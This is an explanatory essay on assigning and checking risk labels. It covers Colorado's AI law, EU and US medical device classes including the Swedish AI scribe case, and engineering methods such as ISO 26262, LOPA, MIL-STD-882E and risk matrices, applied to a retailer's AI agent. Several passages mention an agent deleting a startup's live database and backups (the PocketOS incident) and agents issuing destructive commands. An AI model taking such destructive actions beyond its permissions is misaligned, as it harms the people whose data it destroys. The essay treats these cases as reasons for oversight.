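Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have regulated "high-risk" systems, much as the EU does, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as a lighter-touch regime. The new law drops the high-risk category and applies when automated tools "materially influence" a "consequential decision" about a consumer (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

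The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a consequential decision mainly as one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in one of seven areas:

- education
- employment
- buying or renting a home
- financial and lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and benefits

Colorado's law counts job applicants and employees as consumers. It covers tenant screening and insurance in general, two of the gaps respondents found in Annex III. It does not list policing, border control, the courts or critical infrastructure.

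Colorado's lawmakers excluded many harmless tools by name, including calculators, spell-checkers, databases, advertising and fraud prevention. They also excluded narrow procedural tasks that neither generate a prediction about a person nor materially influence the decision. The EU has a similar exception.

Companies still have to interpret the phrase "materially influence". The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or constraining the options. A CV database that returns everyone with five years' experience arguably constrains the choice, so its maker would face much the same doubt in Colorado as in Europe.

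A wrong label matters less in Colorado, because the label carries lighter duties. A business that uses a covered tool must tell people about it. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the tool's role within 30 days. On request, it must also offer that person a way to correct wrong data and a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The tool's developer must give the business documentation only if the developer marketed, configured or sold the tool for such decisions. An employer that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants may therefore have to notify them and explain its decisions without documentation from the assistant's maker.

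## The case for an outside assessor

Even with a legal list, somebody must decide whether a given product belongs on it. Under the EU AI Act and Colorado's law, that is usually the company selling the product. Someone who gains nothing from a low label could make the decision instead, or at least confirm it.

An outside assessor doesn't pay for the reviews and paperwork that a high label requires, so it has less reason to convince itself that a low one is right. It also sees products from many companies. An assessor who has examined thirty refund agents would know if the retailer's limit for unchecked refunds was unusually generous, while the retailer has only its own agent to judge from.

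Medical devices are the best test of this view because the US has sorted them into risk classes since 1976 and the EU since the 1990s. The outside assessor's role is quite different in the two systems.

### Who sets a device's class

The EU sorts medical devices into four main classes, from lowest risk to highest: I, IIa, IIb and III. As the Swedish Medical Products Agency explains, the manufacturer decides early in development whether its product is a medical device and, if so, which class it belongs to. The class determines how the product gets the CE mark it needs before it can be sold in the EU.

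The manufacturer chooses a device's class by applying the rules in Annex VIII of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It can certify most class I devices itself. From class IIa upwards, it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that public authorities have approved to assess products. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical files, and it can dispute the class. If the two can't agree, a national authority decides.

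This arrangement leaves a gap because a notified body sees a product only if the manufacturer has placed it above class I, or if it is one of a few special kinds, such as sterile devices. The notified body may well notice that a class IIa device should be in IIb. But if a manufacturer wrongly places a device in class I, no notified body has any reason to review it.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the class for each type of medical device and can change it later. An infusion pump, for example, is in class II, whoever makes it. The manufacturer finds the type its product matches. For most class II types, it must then show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, and an FDA reviewer can reject the comparison.

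The two systems also have different defaults. In the US, a new device that matches no existing type starts in class III by law, and its maker has to persuade the FDA to lower the class. The EU's rule for software puts anything that fits none of its descriptions in class I.

American companies still make some of these decisions alone. Most class I device types are exempt from review before sale, and a company can decide without asking the FDA that its software isn't a medical device.

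### Rule 11, line by line

The EU's rule for software is Rule 11 of Annex VIII. It has three parts, two of which have exceptions that raise the class.

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Providing information used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if the decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, if the decisions may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
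| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitoring vital signs, if changes in them could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Anything else | I |

Most disputes concern the first part of the rule, because almost any medical software provides information that somebody uses to make a decision. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree on guidance, accepts this and describes that part as "generally applicable" to all medical device software with a medical purpose. Little software remains in Class I. One example is an app that calculates a user's fertile days to help her conceive.

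The exceptions in the second and third lines depend on how bad the outcome could be, regardless of how likely it is. A strict reader could therefore put a great deal of software in class III, since a mistaken diagnosis could somehow lead to a death. In practice, assessors seem to consider likelihood too. According to one manufacturer's account of the Swedish agency's reasoning, the higher classes apply when a wrong output is reasonably likely to lead to death or serious harm.

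The fourth and fifth lines cover monitoring. Software that tracks a patient's breathing over several weeks would normally be class IIa, but software that monitors the breathing of a patient in intensive care would be class IIb, because a change could be dangerous within minutes.

### The Swedish AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note for the patient's record. It isn't obvious whether such a product provides information for decisions or just saves the doctor some typing.

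Tandem Health, which sells AI scribes in Sweden and other European countries, announced in September 2025 that its product was a CE-marked class I device (Tandem Health, 2025). It described compliance with the EU's Medical Device Regulation as the difference between consumer tools and "medical-grade technology". For a class I device of this kind, the company itself declares that it complies.

The label also affected the scribe's status under the AI Act. Under the Act's product route, AI in a medical device is high-risk only if the device needs a third-party assessment. In answers to customers' questions that month, Tandem Health explained that class I software such as an AI scribe was therefore not high-risk. The manufacturer's single decision to label the scribe class I had exempted it from both assessment by a notified body and the AI Act's heavier duties.

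In early 2026 the Swedish agency, Läkemedelsverket, began inspecting AI scribes on the Swedish market to check whether their makers had classified them correctly. The most detailed account of its reasoning is Tandem Health's *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe*, a summary of the agency's preliminary report (reference 6.6.3-2025-109474) that the company published on 27 May 2026 with the agency's permission.

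The inspectors compared the scribe's stated purpose with its marketing, instructions and actual use. They also read parts of the technical file, watched a live demonstration and ran their own test with simulated consultations. They concluded that the product belonged in "at minimum Class IIa" and that classifying it as class I was not compatible with the regulation.

In Tandem's summary, the agency reasoned that a scribe's note can influence later decisions, because it stays in the record and clinicians rely on it as the patient's care continues. The agency also found that the scribe did more than transcribe, because it drew inferences from the conversation and organised the clinical content. A scribe's maker might argue instead that the note is finished too late to influence the doctor's choice of treatment.

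Tandem's own risk file also counted against it, because it listed delayed diagnosis due to misinterpreted information as a possible harm from the product. If a bad note can delay a diagnosis, then people use the note in making one. The agency chose class IIa rather than a higher class because it judged that the likely consequences of a wrong note, though real, were not severe enough.

The agency recorded the wrong class as a "minor" nonconformity. Its stated reasons were that the product already had a CE mark and that Tandem had already reviewed the class and was preparing for class IIa certification when the inspectors came. A notified body then assessed the scribe, which received its class IIa certificate on 21 May 2026, and the agency considered the problem remedied from that date. The certificate came more than eight months after Tandem's class I announcement, and Tandem mentions no withdrawal,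 suspension or recall in the meantime.

Tandem admits that it made a classification error and has a commercial interest in the subject. That interest is considerable, because the company advertises its certificate in *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR Class IIa* (Tandem Health, 2026), and a ruling that scribes can't be class I would be awkward for any rival still in that class. The agency's conclusions are probably reliable because they appear as translated quotations, but most of the reasoning is in the company's words. The agency planned to issue its final report later in 2026.

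The Tandem case supports outside assessment, but less strongly than it might seem to. A public agency with no product to sell examined the scribe and gave a clear answer, which Tandem accepted. But Tandem was already changing the scribe's class, so the inspection may have confirmed the correction more than caused it. The inspection also took place because the agency had chosen to look at scribes that year. The notified body, which is supposed to be the regular check, became involved only after Tandem had decided to seek a higher class.

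### When outsiders disagree

Two months later, Britain's regulator, the MHRA, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance for Great Britain published on 29 July, a scribe isn't a medical device if it only summarises a consultation for a clinician to check, or if it drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record. It becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests without asking a clinician.

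The two regulators disagree about what a clinical note is for. The Swedish agency considered what happens to the note after the appointment, when other clinicians act on it. The MHRA regards the summary as a record of what two people discussed. Its usefulness for later decisions doesn't give the software a medical purpose, in the same way that a digital copy of a medical textbook isn't a diagnostic tool. (Great Britain has its own device regulations, based on an older EU directive, but they too depend on the manufacturer's intended purpose.)

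NHS England, which runs the health service, had already notified providers in June 2025 that scribes were class I devices (Canadian Healthcare Network, *NHS ruling ignites global debate*, 2025). Within about thirteen months, three public bodies with no financial stake in scribes had given much the same kind of product three different labels: class I, at least class IIa, and not a device. NHS England's view carries less weight because it isn't the device regulator, but removing the financial stake still didn't produce agreement.

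The British ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, because they argue it leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. At the end of August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England had found both kinds of error. None of the 27 scribes in use was regulated as a medical device. The errors make it harder to treat the notes as mere administration, because a wrong drug name can mislead the next doctor who reads the record, but they don't prove that certified scribes do better.

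### Regulators move the line

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the MDR, including Rule 11. Under the new wording, more software would start in class I, and its class would rise with the seriousness of the patient's situation.

Software makers have long complained that Rule 11 puts their products in too high a risk class. Many programs that were in class I under the older directive now need assessment by a notified body, even where a mistake would do little harm. A small company that sells a symptom diary for adjusting hay fever treatment has to go through much the same procedure as one whose software guides treatment for a far more serious condition. About 90% of medical device companies are small or medium-sized, so the burden is widespread.

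That figure comes from the Swedish agency Läkemedelsverket, which opposes the change. Its formal opinion of 9 April, *Yttrande över remissen Europeiska kommissionens förslag till översyn av det medicintekniska regelverket* (2026), welcomes much of the Commission's package but rejects the new Rule 11. The agency warns that the change could weaken control of medical software, add to the workload of the authorities that police the market, and make definitions and classes less clear. At about the same time, the agency was inspecting scribes under the existing rule.

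If nearly everything is in class IIa, the class is a poor guide to risk, and notified bodies spend time on harmless products. But if more software moves to class I, more manufacturers will decide alone that their products need no outside review. Some scribes might qualify for class I again, depending on how authorities read the new wording. Tandem would then have gone through a notified body for a class that its competitors no longer needed.

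The Commission also proposed moving medical devices out of the AI Act's main product list. Läkemedelsverket expects this to make classification less predictable, because it would depend more on judgements about function and use. It warns that authorities could miss high-risk systems and would find it harder to notice when a product gradually goes from low risk to high risk.

The FDA has moved its line too, for software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some of this "clinical decision support" software out of the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must pass four tests:

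- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't mainly rely on the software.

In September 2022 the FDA issued guidance in which it interpreted the third test narrowly. Software that offered a list of options could be exempt, but software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment was a device. Software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, was also a device. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions, which gets worse when people have no time to think.

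Suppose a program reads a patient's record and recommends an antibiotic. Under the 2022 guidance, it could avoid being labeled a device if it displayed three drugs, but not if it displayed only the best one. A company therefore had a reason to add two inferior drugs to the screen, even though they would do little to help the patient.

The FDA relaxed this in January 2026, when it announced that it would not enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software passes the other tests. Such software is still labeled a device, and the FDA could resume enforcement without any new law. Time-critical decisions stayed outside the exemption, now mainly under the fourth test, because a clinician who has to act at once can't review the software's reasons first.

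The FDA changed its reading of the law between the two documents, although Congress hadn't changed the law itself. As a result, an antibiotic program that was a regulated device in December could go on sale without clearance in January. The new position on single recommendations seems more sensible than the old one, but a company can't count on a stable label just because a regulator is responsible for it. The treatment of urgent decisions has been more stable, and it suggests asking whether the person who is supposed to check an AI agent's action would have time to do so.

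### The price of a second opinion

Outside assessment needs enough assessors. When the MDR began to apply in May 2021, there were very few notified bodies, according to the Swedish Government Offices (Regeringskansliet). The EU has since designated 51 under the regulation. In the meantime, it had to give existing products until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly because the notified bodies couldn't certify everything in time and hospitals risked losing devices they needed.

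Public agencies are also short of capacity. Sjöåker (2026), in *Erfarenheter från Läkemedelsverkets tillsyn*, a presentation of the Swedish agency's own experience, counts 158 supervision cases and 21 inspections in 2025. That year the agency also wrote to 106 manufacturers with class I products under the older directive, including 65 software makers, mainly to check their registrations and whether they met the conditions for staying on the market. Common faults included mistakes about whether a product was a device or which class it belonged to. Sjöåker doesn't say how common these mistakes were, but no notified body would normally have checked this group.

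The Swedish National Audit Office's *Supervision of medical devices is ineffective* (2025) concludes that the state's supervision has been too limited for the size of the market. One reason is that the supervising agency prioritized other work, such as developing regulations. Regulators that lack staff may also pass work back to the companies they regulate, as the US aviation regulator did with parts of the Boeing 737 MAX certification.

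Outside review also causes delay, which matters most for products that change often, like the retailer's agent. If an assessor has to approve each significant change, the retailer will either wait or save up its changes for one large release, and a release with twenty changes is harder to check than a release with one. The assessor could approve a range of changes in advance, but then someone, usually the retailer, would have to decide whether each new change falls within that range.

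Notified bodies charge the manufacturers they assess, and manufacturers can choose which one to approach. EU law limits shopping around. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. The FDA charges fees too, but a company that dislikes its decision can't simply go to another regulator.

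The notified bodies depend on this income. The Commission has proposed lower fees for small companies, and Läkemedelsverket worries that notified bodies would then turn small companies away or charge large ones more. It also fears that the package as a whole could make some notified bodies unprofitable and drive them out of the market. An assessor that could go out of business for lack of clients has some stake in the result, even if it never favours a client.

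The same proposal would reduce how much these assessors check. In classes IIa and IIb, a notified body would examine one representative device from each product group before issuing a certificate. It would no longer sample technical files during yearly supervision, and certificates would no longer expire. Läkemedelsverket points out that a manufacturer could then add new products to a certificate without any notified body ever reading their technical files, even though the products' class label implies independent assessment.

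An outside assessor also depends heavily on what the manufacturer tells it. The MHRA gives an example of two scribes that each produce only a summary of a consultation. The one described as a documentation aid isn't a medical device, but the one whose manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is.

There is some reason for this, since a doctor who has read the second claim may trust the summary more. And the MHRA doesn't accept every description. A company that advertises "insights" with suggested diagnoses has a medical device, regardless of its disclaimers. The Swedish inspectors went further and tested the product. But a test with simulated consultations shows how the software behaves on the day of the test, and the company wrote the risk file that helped to settle Tandem's class. A manufacturer that had thought less carefully about delayed diagnoses would have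 given the inspectors less information.

### How independent the assessor has to be

Engineers have a cheaper version of outside assessment, in which more dangerous systems need more independent assessors. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes between an independent person, department and organisation. At SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, a person who didn't work on the design may assess the system, while SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. At SIL 2 a person may be enough, and at SIL 3 a department, but the standard requires one step more independence if the design is new or complex, or if the company has little experience with similar designs.

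A rule like this could fail in the same way as the EU's device classes. If a team wrongly chose SIL 1, it would also get the least independent assessor, who might be less likely to challenge the choice. IEC 61508 deals with this by using a different scale for the early work, including the hazard analysis and the choice of SIL. On that scale, the required independence depends on the worst consequence of a failure. If several people could die, the assessor must come from at least a separate department, whatever SIL the team has in mind.

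ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, goes further. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, with a category below A for hazards that ordinary quality management can handle. The higher the grade, the more independent the assessor of the finished design's overall safety must be. ASIL D needs an assessor from another department or organisation, with separate management and no say over the product's release, while ASIL A has no such requirement. But the hazard analysis, where the team chooses the grade, always needs a review with the highest level of independence. Even a team that decides its function needs no safety grade must have an outsider review that decision, whereas a manufacturer that decides on class I under the MDR usually doesn't need an outside review.

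These standards allow assessors to work for the same company as the designers. A colleague in another department has no part in the design, but their employer still loses money if the product is late, so they are less independent than a public agency, though much easier to find. The retailer could ask someone from its security team, who has no targets for refund speed, to review the label on each of the agent's tools. That person would need to include the tools rated low, because nobody else will check those ratings.

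## The case for calculating the label

When three public bodies gave AI scribes three different labels, they disagreed about what a clinical note is for, and nobody could settle that by checking a calculation. Engineers who design safety systems for cars, chemical plants and weapons prefer a label that somebody can check, so they use a written method to turn a few estimates into a grade. Anyone with the same estimates can repeat the calculation, and a person who disputes the grade has to say which estimate is wrong.

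Suppose the retailer's security reviewer wants a high label for database edits and the refunds manager wants a low one. If both have to write down how often the agent would make a destructive edit and how often the backup would fail, they may find that they disagree only about how often the backup would fail. They can settle that in an afternoon by trying to restore the database from the backup.

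A calculation can also justify a lower label. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) recall in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that some early safety standards in the 1990s would have set a minimum safety integrity level (SIL) for any hazard with a given consequence, with little regard for the safeguards a plant already had. Bridges and Dowell helped to create layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a calculation that gives credit for those safeguards. Some of its originators needed it to argue against such rules. A law that lists high-risk uses can also be criticized for giving little weight to existing safeguards.

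### Three scores for a car

The car industry's method is the easiest to follow. Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It covers how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault could hurt someone.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

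They then look up the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) in a table. This is the part for S3 hazards, as reproduced by Malm and colleagues. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough.

| S3 hazards | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to control (C1) | QM | QM | A | B |
| Normally controllable (C2) | QM | A | B | C |
| Difficult or impossible to control (C3) | A | B | C | D |

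Suppose a fault could lock the steering at motorway speed. People could die (S3), cars are often on motorways (E4) and the driver can do almost nothing (C3), so the label is ASIL D. Another steering fault could be just as deadly, but it matters only in less common conditions (E3) and most drivers could correct it (C2). Its label is ASIL B, two grades lower, because it is rated one step lower on each of two scales.

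An engineer can reproduce the whole table by adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM, as does a zero on any scale. Adding scores is a rough way of multiplying if each step stands for a tenfold change. The standard for farm and forestry machines, ISO 25119, has a similar table and defines tenfold steps on two of the scales. A hazard scores E3 if it is present for 1–10% of operating time and E4 if it is present for more than 10%. It scores C2 if fewer than one person in ten would fail to control it, and C1 if fewer than one in a hundred would.

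Nobody has measured how many severe injuries are as bad as one death, so the severity scale contains a value judgement. But the committee that wrote the standard made that judgement once, for every manufacturer, so a company can't quietly choose a more convenient one.

Controllability matters most for machines that act alone. A manufacturer can claim C1 or C2 only if someone can take over. If software is driving while the person behind the wheel reads, any rating below C3 is hard to defend.

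Malm and colleagues warn that a calculated label can't be more accurate than the scores behind it, which are almost always uncertain, and that analysts with different backgrounds typically reach different answers. Still, two engineers who disagree about an ASIL can see whether they disagree about how severe the injury would be, how often the driving situation occurs, or how easily the driver could prevent the harm.

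### Multiplying out the safeguards

Chemical plants often use LOPA, which works with frequencies instead of scores. *LOPA* (King, 2015) describes how a team starts with one possible accident and lists the failures that could set it off, the independent safeguards that could stop it, and any other conditions needed for harm, such as a spark or a person nearby. For each initial failure, the team multiplies its frequency by the probabilities that each safeguard fails and each condition holds. The team can also leave a proposed safeguard out of the calculation to work out how reliable it needs to be.

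Suppose a control fault makes a tank of flammable liquid start to overfill once every ten years. An alarm sounds, but one time in ten nobody stops the flow. The spilled liquid ignites half the time. The plant's owner will tolerate one fatal fire in 100,000 years and wants to know how reliable an automatic shut-off must be.

| | Someone nearby 10% of the time | Someone nearby 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
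| Overfilling starts, per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alarm fails to prevent it | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Liquid ignites | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Someone is there | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fatal fires per year without a shut-off | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Tolerable fatal fires per year | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Highest acceptable failure probability | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Label for the shut-off | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |

To get the failure probability, the team divides the tolerable frequency by the frequency without a shut-off. The label then comes from the bands in IEC 61508, which Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, sets out. If a plant needs a protective function no more than once a year, SIL 1 means that the function fails between one time in 10 and one time in 100. SIL 2 means between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and each further level is ten times stricter. (Functions that work continuously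 have a separate scale of failures per hour.)

The tank and the alarm are the same in both columns, and only the time people spend nearby differs. The label changes when that time passes 20%, or just under five hours a day, so a new shift pattern could mean the plant needs a better shut-off.

Bridges and colleagues recommend a value of 0.1 for remote areas where people spend less than an hour a day, and 0.5 for areas where they spend less than eight hours. But if workers walk over to the tank when the alarm sounds, the value should be 1, because the accident itself brings them there. The shut-off would then need a failure probability of 0.002, which is still SIL 2.

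The retailer could do a similar calculation for its agent. Suppose the agent tries to run a destructive command twice a year, a permission filter misses one such command in ten, and the backup fails to restore one time in twenty. Without a human check, the retailer would lose its data 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. If it will tolerate one such loss every thousand years, its reviewer may miss no more than one bad command in ten. This limit is more useful than a rule that "a person must approve", because the retailer can test it by planting bad commands and counting how many the reviewer catches.

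Multiplying like this works only if the safeguards fail independently. In the PocketOS incident, the agent deleted the startup's live database and its backups together. If the retailer's agent could do the same, the backup would offer no protection, so its value should be 1 instead of 0.05. The reviewer would then have to catch at least 199 of every 200 bad commands, which would be hard for a clerk to do.

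### Software that acts alone

LOPA depends on failure rates, which new software doesn't have. The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, grades most hazards by severity and probability, but it states that the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". For software, engineers instead combine the severity of a possible accident with how much control the software has.

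The severity categories cover money as well as injuries and environmental damage. A loss of at least $1 million but less than $10 million counts as "critical". Suppose losing the order history would cost the retailer $2 million. Although the standard is meant for military systems, the retailer could use its matrix to grade four versions of the same agent.

| What the agent does | Control category | Criticality index | Minimum checks |
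|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a clerk information that may help with an edit | Influential | 4 | Safety-specific testing |
| Prepares an edit that a clerk must complete, with several independent safeguards | Redundant fault tolerant | 3 | In-depth testing, plus analysis of requirements and architecture |
| Makes the edit, but an independent safeguard has time to stop it | Semi-autonomous | 2 | The same, plus analysis of the design |
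| Makes the edit, with no assured way to stop it in time | Autonomous | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code |

The task and the possible loss are the same in every row. The label gets stricter only because the retailer has removed first the person and then the other safeguards. A company that removes an approval step to save time therefore has to spend more on checking the software.

Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, human oversight can't lower a label. Both positions make sense because the EU label determines which legal protections people get, while the military index determines how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. Under the military standard, a "semi-autonomous" rating requires a planned way to detect the problem and enough time to intervene, so an agent shouldn't get a lower rating because a clerk approves every prompt by reflex. If the accident would be catastrophic,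 autonomous and semi-autonomous software both get the strictest index.

If a team skips the checks required at the strictest level, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager then has to decide whether to pay for the checks or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk, so a named person is responsible for either choice.

The method is harder to apply to a language model because engineers can analyse the code around the model but can't read the model's billions of numerical weights line by line. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* explains that hazards from AI and autonomy belong in the standard's safety process, but this leaves open what should replace code analysis for a model.

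The result also depends on which version of the table the engineers use. The standard allows programs to adapt its tables with official approval. One U.S. Air Force test complex has its own version of the software matrix and treats what the standard calls "serious" risk as "high". The same software could get a stricter label there than at another base, even if both did the calculation correctly.

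### Cooking the numbers

People who want a particular label can choose their inputs to get it. Bridges and colleagues often see analysts "cook" the numbers when a calculated risk is too high. The analysts add conditions that lower the risk, and many of those conditions may not apply.

King gives an example from a real assessment. The team multiplied three probabilities:

- 0.0027 for the share of time when the plant was vulnerable, which is about one day a year
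- 0.1 for the chance that a vessel would fail
- 0.5 for the chance of ignition

Together these figures made the accident look more than 7,000 times less likely before the team had counted any safeguards. A shut-off credited with the same reduction would need a rating of at least SIL 3 and a great deal of scrutiny. King considers the first figure the most abused in LOPA. It is valid only if the plant can guarantee that a fault appearing on any of the other 364 days won't last until the vulnerable day, which few plants can do.

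In another assessment, the team assumed that a high-temperature alarm would fail only one time in ten. King checked the manual and found instructions to look at some valves and the gas flow, but none to do anything that would stop the temperature from rising. The manual described the consequence of ignoring the alarm as small and commercial, while the team's scenario had up to 16 deaths. The operator would have had only a few minutes to act. King concluded that the team should have given the alarm no credit.

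Inputs can push the label up as well as down. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through a pressure vessel that could burst if it overfilled. His basic calculation gives SIL 2 for the emergency pressure trip. Several defensible changes give other labels:

| Change to the basic calculation | Label |
|---|---|
| Assume that someone is always nearby | SIL 3 |
| None | SIL 2 |
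| Tolerate one death in 100,000 years instead of one in a million | SIL 1 |
| Count the ordinary pressure controller as a safeguard | SIL 1 |
| Also count the fact that operators use that controller every six weeks and would notice a fault | No SIL needed |

Beedle's estimate of the frequency of a fatal accident differs by a factor of 4,000 between his strictest and most generous assumptions. He suggests that the quality of the failure data accounts for less than 10% of the accuracy of a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), and that the analysts' assumptions account for the rest.

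Beedle defends LOPA, even though this seems to undermine its selling point, which is that anyone can check it. He argues that his basic calculation was perfectly adequate, and that the mistake would be to buy a SIL 2 trip without asking what had produced the answer. When he asked, he found that changing the pump could keep the pressure too low to burst the vessel. That would remove the hazard and probably cost less than the new trip.

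The written record also lets an outsider catch a bad assessment. King could show that the alarm deserved no credit because the team had written 0.1 next to it. If the team had simply agreed that the risk was "medium", he would have had nothing to check. He recommends that teams write a reason beside every number, and that any claim of more than a hundredfold reduction from conditions such as ignition and absence get a closer review. He also warns against filling in the sheet before the meeting, because teams tend to accept whatever is already there. The same could happen if the retailer asks an AI model to draft its risk assessment.

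Bridges and colleagues also favour calculating less often. LOPA's originators expected companies to use it for a few per cent of accident scenarios, after an experienced team had judged the rest. Some companies now use it for every scenario, which leaves less time to look for hazards nobody has thought of.

### How a risk matrix gets the order wrong

Many organisations avoid the numbers LOPA requires by using a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that such a grid can put risks in the wrong order, however carefully people fill it in.

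Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) is a readable account of the proof. Cox measures risk as probability times loss and starts from modest requirements. Every red risk should be larger than every green one. A small increase in probability and loss shouldn't move a risk straight from green to red. As far as possible, equal risks should get the same colour if they are clearly high or clearly low. On a three-by-three grid with three colours, only one colouring meets these requirements. The lowest row and the lowest column are green, the cell with the highest probability and loss is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

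Even that grid can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the retailer divides the probability and loss scales into equal thirds, with losses running from zero to $1 million. Risk A has a 35% chance of costing $350,000. Both figures are just inside the middle third, so the grid rates A as medium. Risk B has a 30% chance of costing $950,000, but 30% is in the lowest third, so the grid rates B as low. The retailer would deal with A first, although B's expected loss of $285,000 is more than twice A's $122,500.

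No choice of colours can prevent this. If the probability halves and the loss doubles, the expected loss stays the same, so risks of equal size lie along a curve. The edges of the cells are straight, so some of these curves will always cross from one colour into another.

The errors are worst when the more likely accidents do less damage. A simpler grid might split each scale in half and rate a risk as medium if one score is high, and low if neither is. A 70% chance of losing $50,000 and a 5% chance of losing $700,000 would both be medium, with an expected loss of $35,000 each. A 40% chance of losing $350,000 would be low, though its expected loss is $140,000. With risks like these, the retailer would do better to toss a coin than to use the grid. AI agents may well produce such risks, since they make many small mistakes and, very occasionally, a large one such as deleting a database.

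The military standard's risk matrix has the same flaw, at least if only money counts. It rates an "improbable" loss of just under $1 million as medium, although "improbable" means less than one chance in a million, which makes the expected loss less than a dollar. It rates an "occasional" loss of $90,000 as low, although the expected loss would be $90 even if "occasional" meant only one chance in a thousand. In practice, many people don't use the best available colours either. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, summarises a review of oil industry papers in which most of the matrices had inconsistent colours, including some red cells that were less risky than yellow ones.

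Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts many of these limitations but finds that a matrix can still help a workshop produce timely results and present them clearly. In a reply to Cox, he also points out that the example categories in Cox's paper were poorly defined. This is a reasonable defence of the matrix as a way to start a discussion, but a weaker one when the colour decides whether a person checks the agent's work, because a wrong colour can then leave work unchecked that needed checking. Cox himself recommended caution and did not call for a ban.

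A matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. LOPA largely avoids this problem because it multiplies actual numbers and puts the result into a band only at the end. But it needs figures that people may have to guess, while a matrix needs little data.

### What a SIL doesn't prove

Redmill objects to how people use the label once they have it. A SIL is a target, but people often treat it as evidence that the safeguard meets that target.

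With simple hardware, the two can be close, since engineers know how often a standard valve sticks. Software faults come from mistakes in specification, design or coding rather than wear, and testers would need an impractically long time to show that dangerous failures are as rare as a high SIL requires. Standards therefore use the SIL to decide how rigorously a team must develop the software. Redmill warns that following the SIL 3 process doesn't guarantee a SIL 3 system and only gives people more reason for confidence.

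He found several other misuses:

- Suppliers advertised products such as "a SIL 3 pump", although how safe a pump is depends on the plant around it.
- Engineers reused a system in a new setting because the required SIL was the same, even though the new setting might need different qualities, such as quick recovery after a crash.
- Someone told him that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". A British defence standard allowed some combinations like this under strict conditions, but the speaker was discussing IEC 61508, which did not.

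The last mistake was easy to make because the standards Redmill compared derived their levels differently. IEC 61508 based them on how much risk a safeguard had to remove, a British motor industry guideline on how badly the driver would lose control, and the defence standard on both consequence and probability. "SIL 3" is therefore ambiguous unless people name the standard.

People can easily make the same errors with AI products. If a software company sold an agent as "certified for high-criticality tasks", the retailer would still need to know what the agent could delete in the retailer's systems. A safeguard can also create new hazards. Redmill's example is a fire-suppression system that discharges into a room full of people when there is no fire. Similarly, a filter that stops the retailer's agent halfway through a refund could leave the customer without the refund or any record of the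 request.

Redmill calls SILs "useful but not indispensable". Engineers could state the failure rate they need instead, and they have to do a thorough safety analysis before they can choose a SIL anyway. But he doesn't suggest giving up the label, and keeping it is practical because a company can design four sets of safeguards and train its staff to use them, but can't design a new set for every possible failure rate.

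### Failures without a record and harms without a unit

Someone has to imagine the accident before using any of these methods. In 2005 a petrol tank at Buncefield in England overflowed, and the explosions and fire engulfed 20 large tanks and cost about £1 billion. According to Bridges and colleagues, most analysts assessing that tank beforehand would have expected a pool of burning petrol around it, because people believed that petrol didn't easily explode in the open. They could have multiplied every probability correctly and still got the wrong label because they had left out the explosion.

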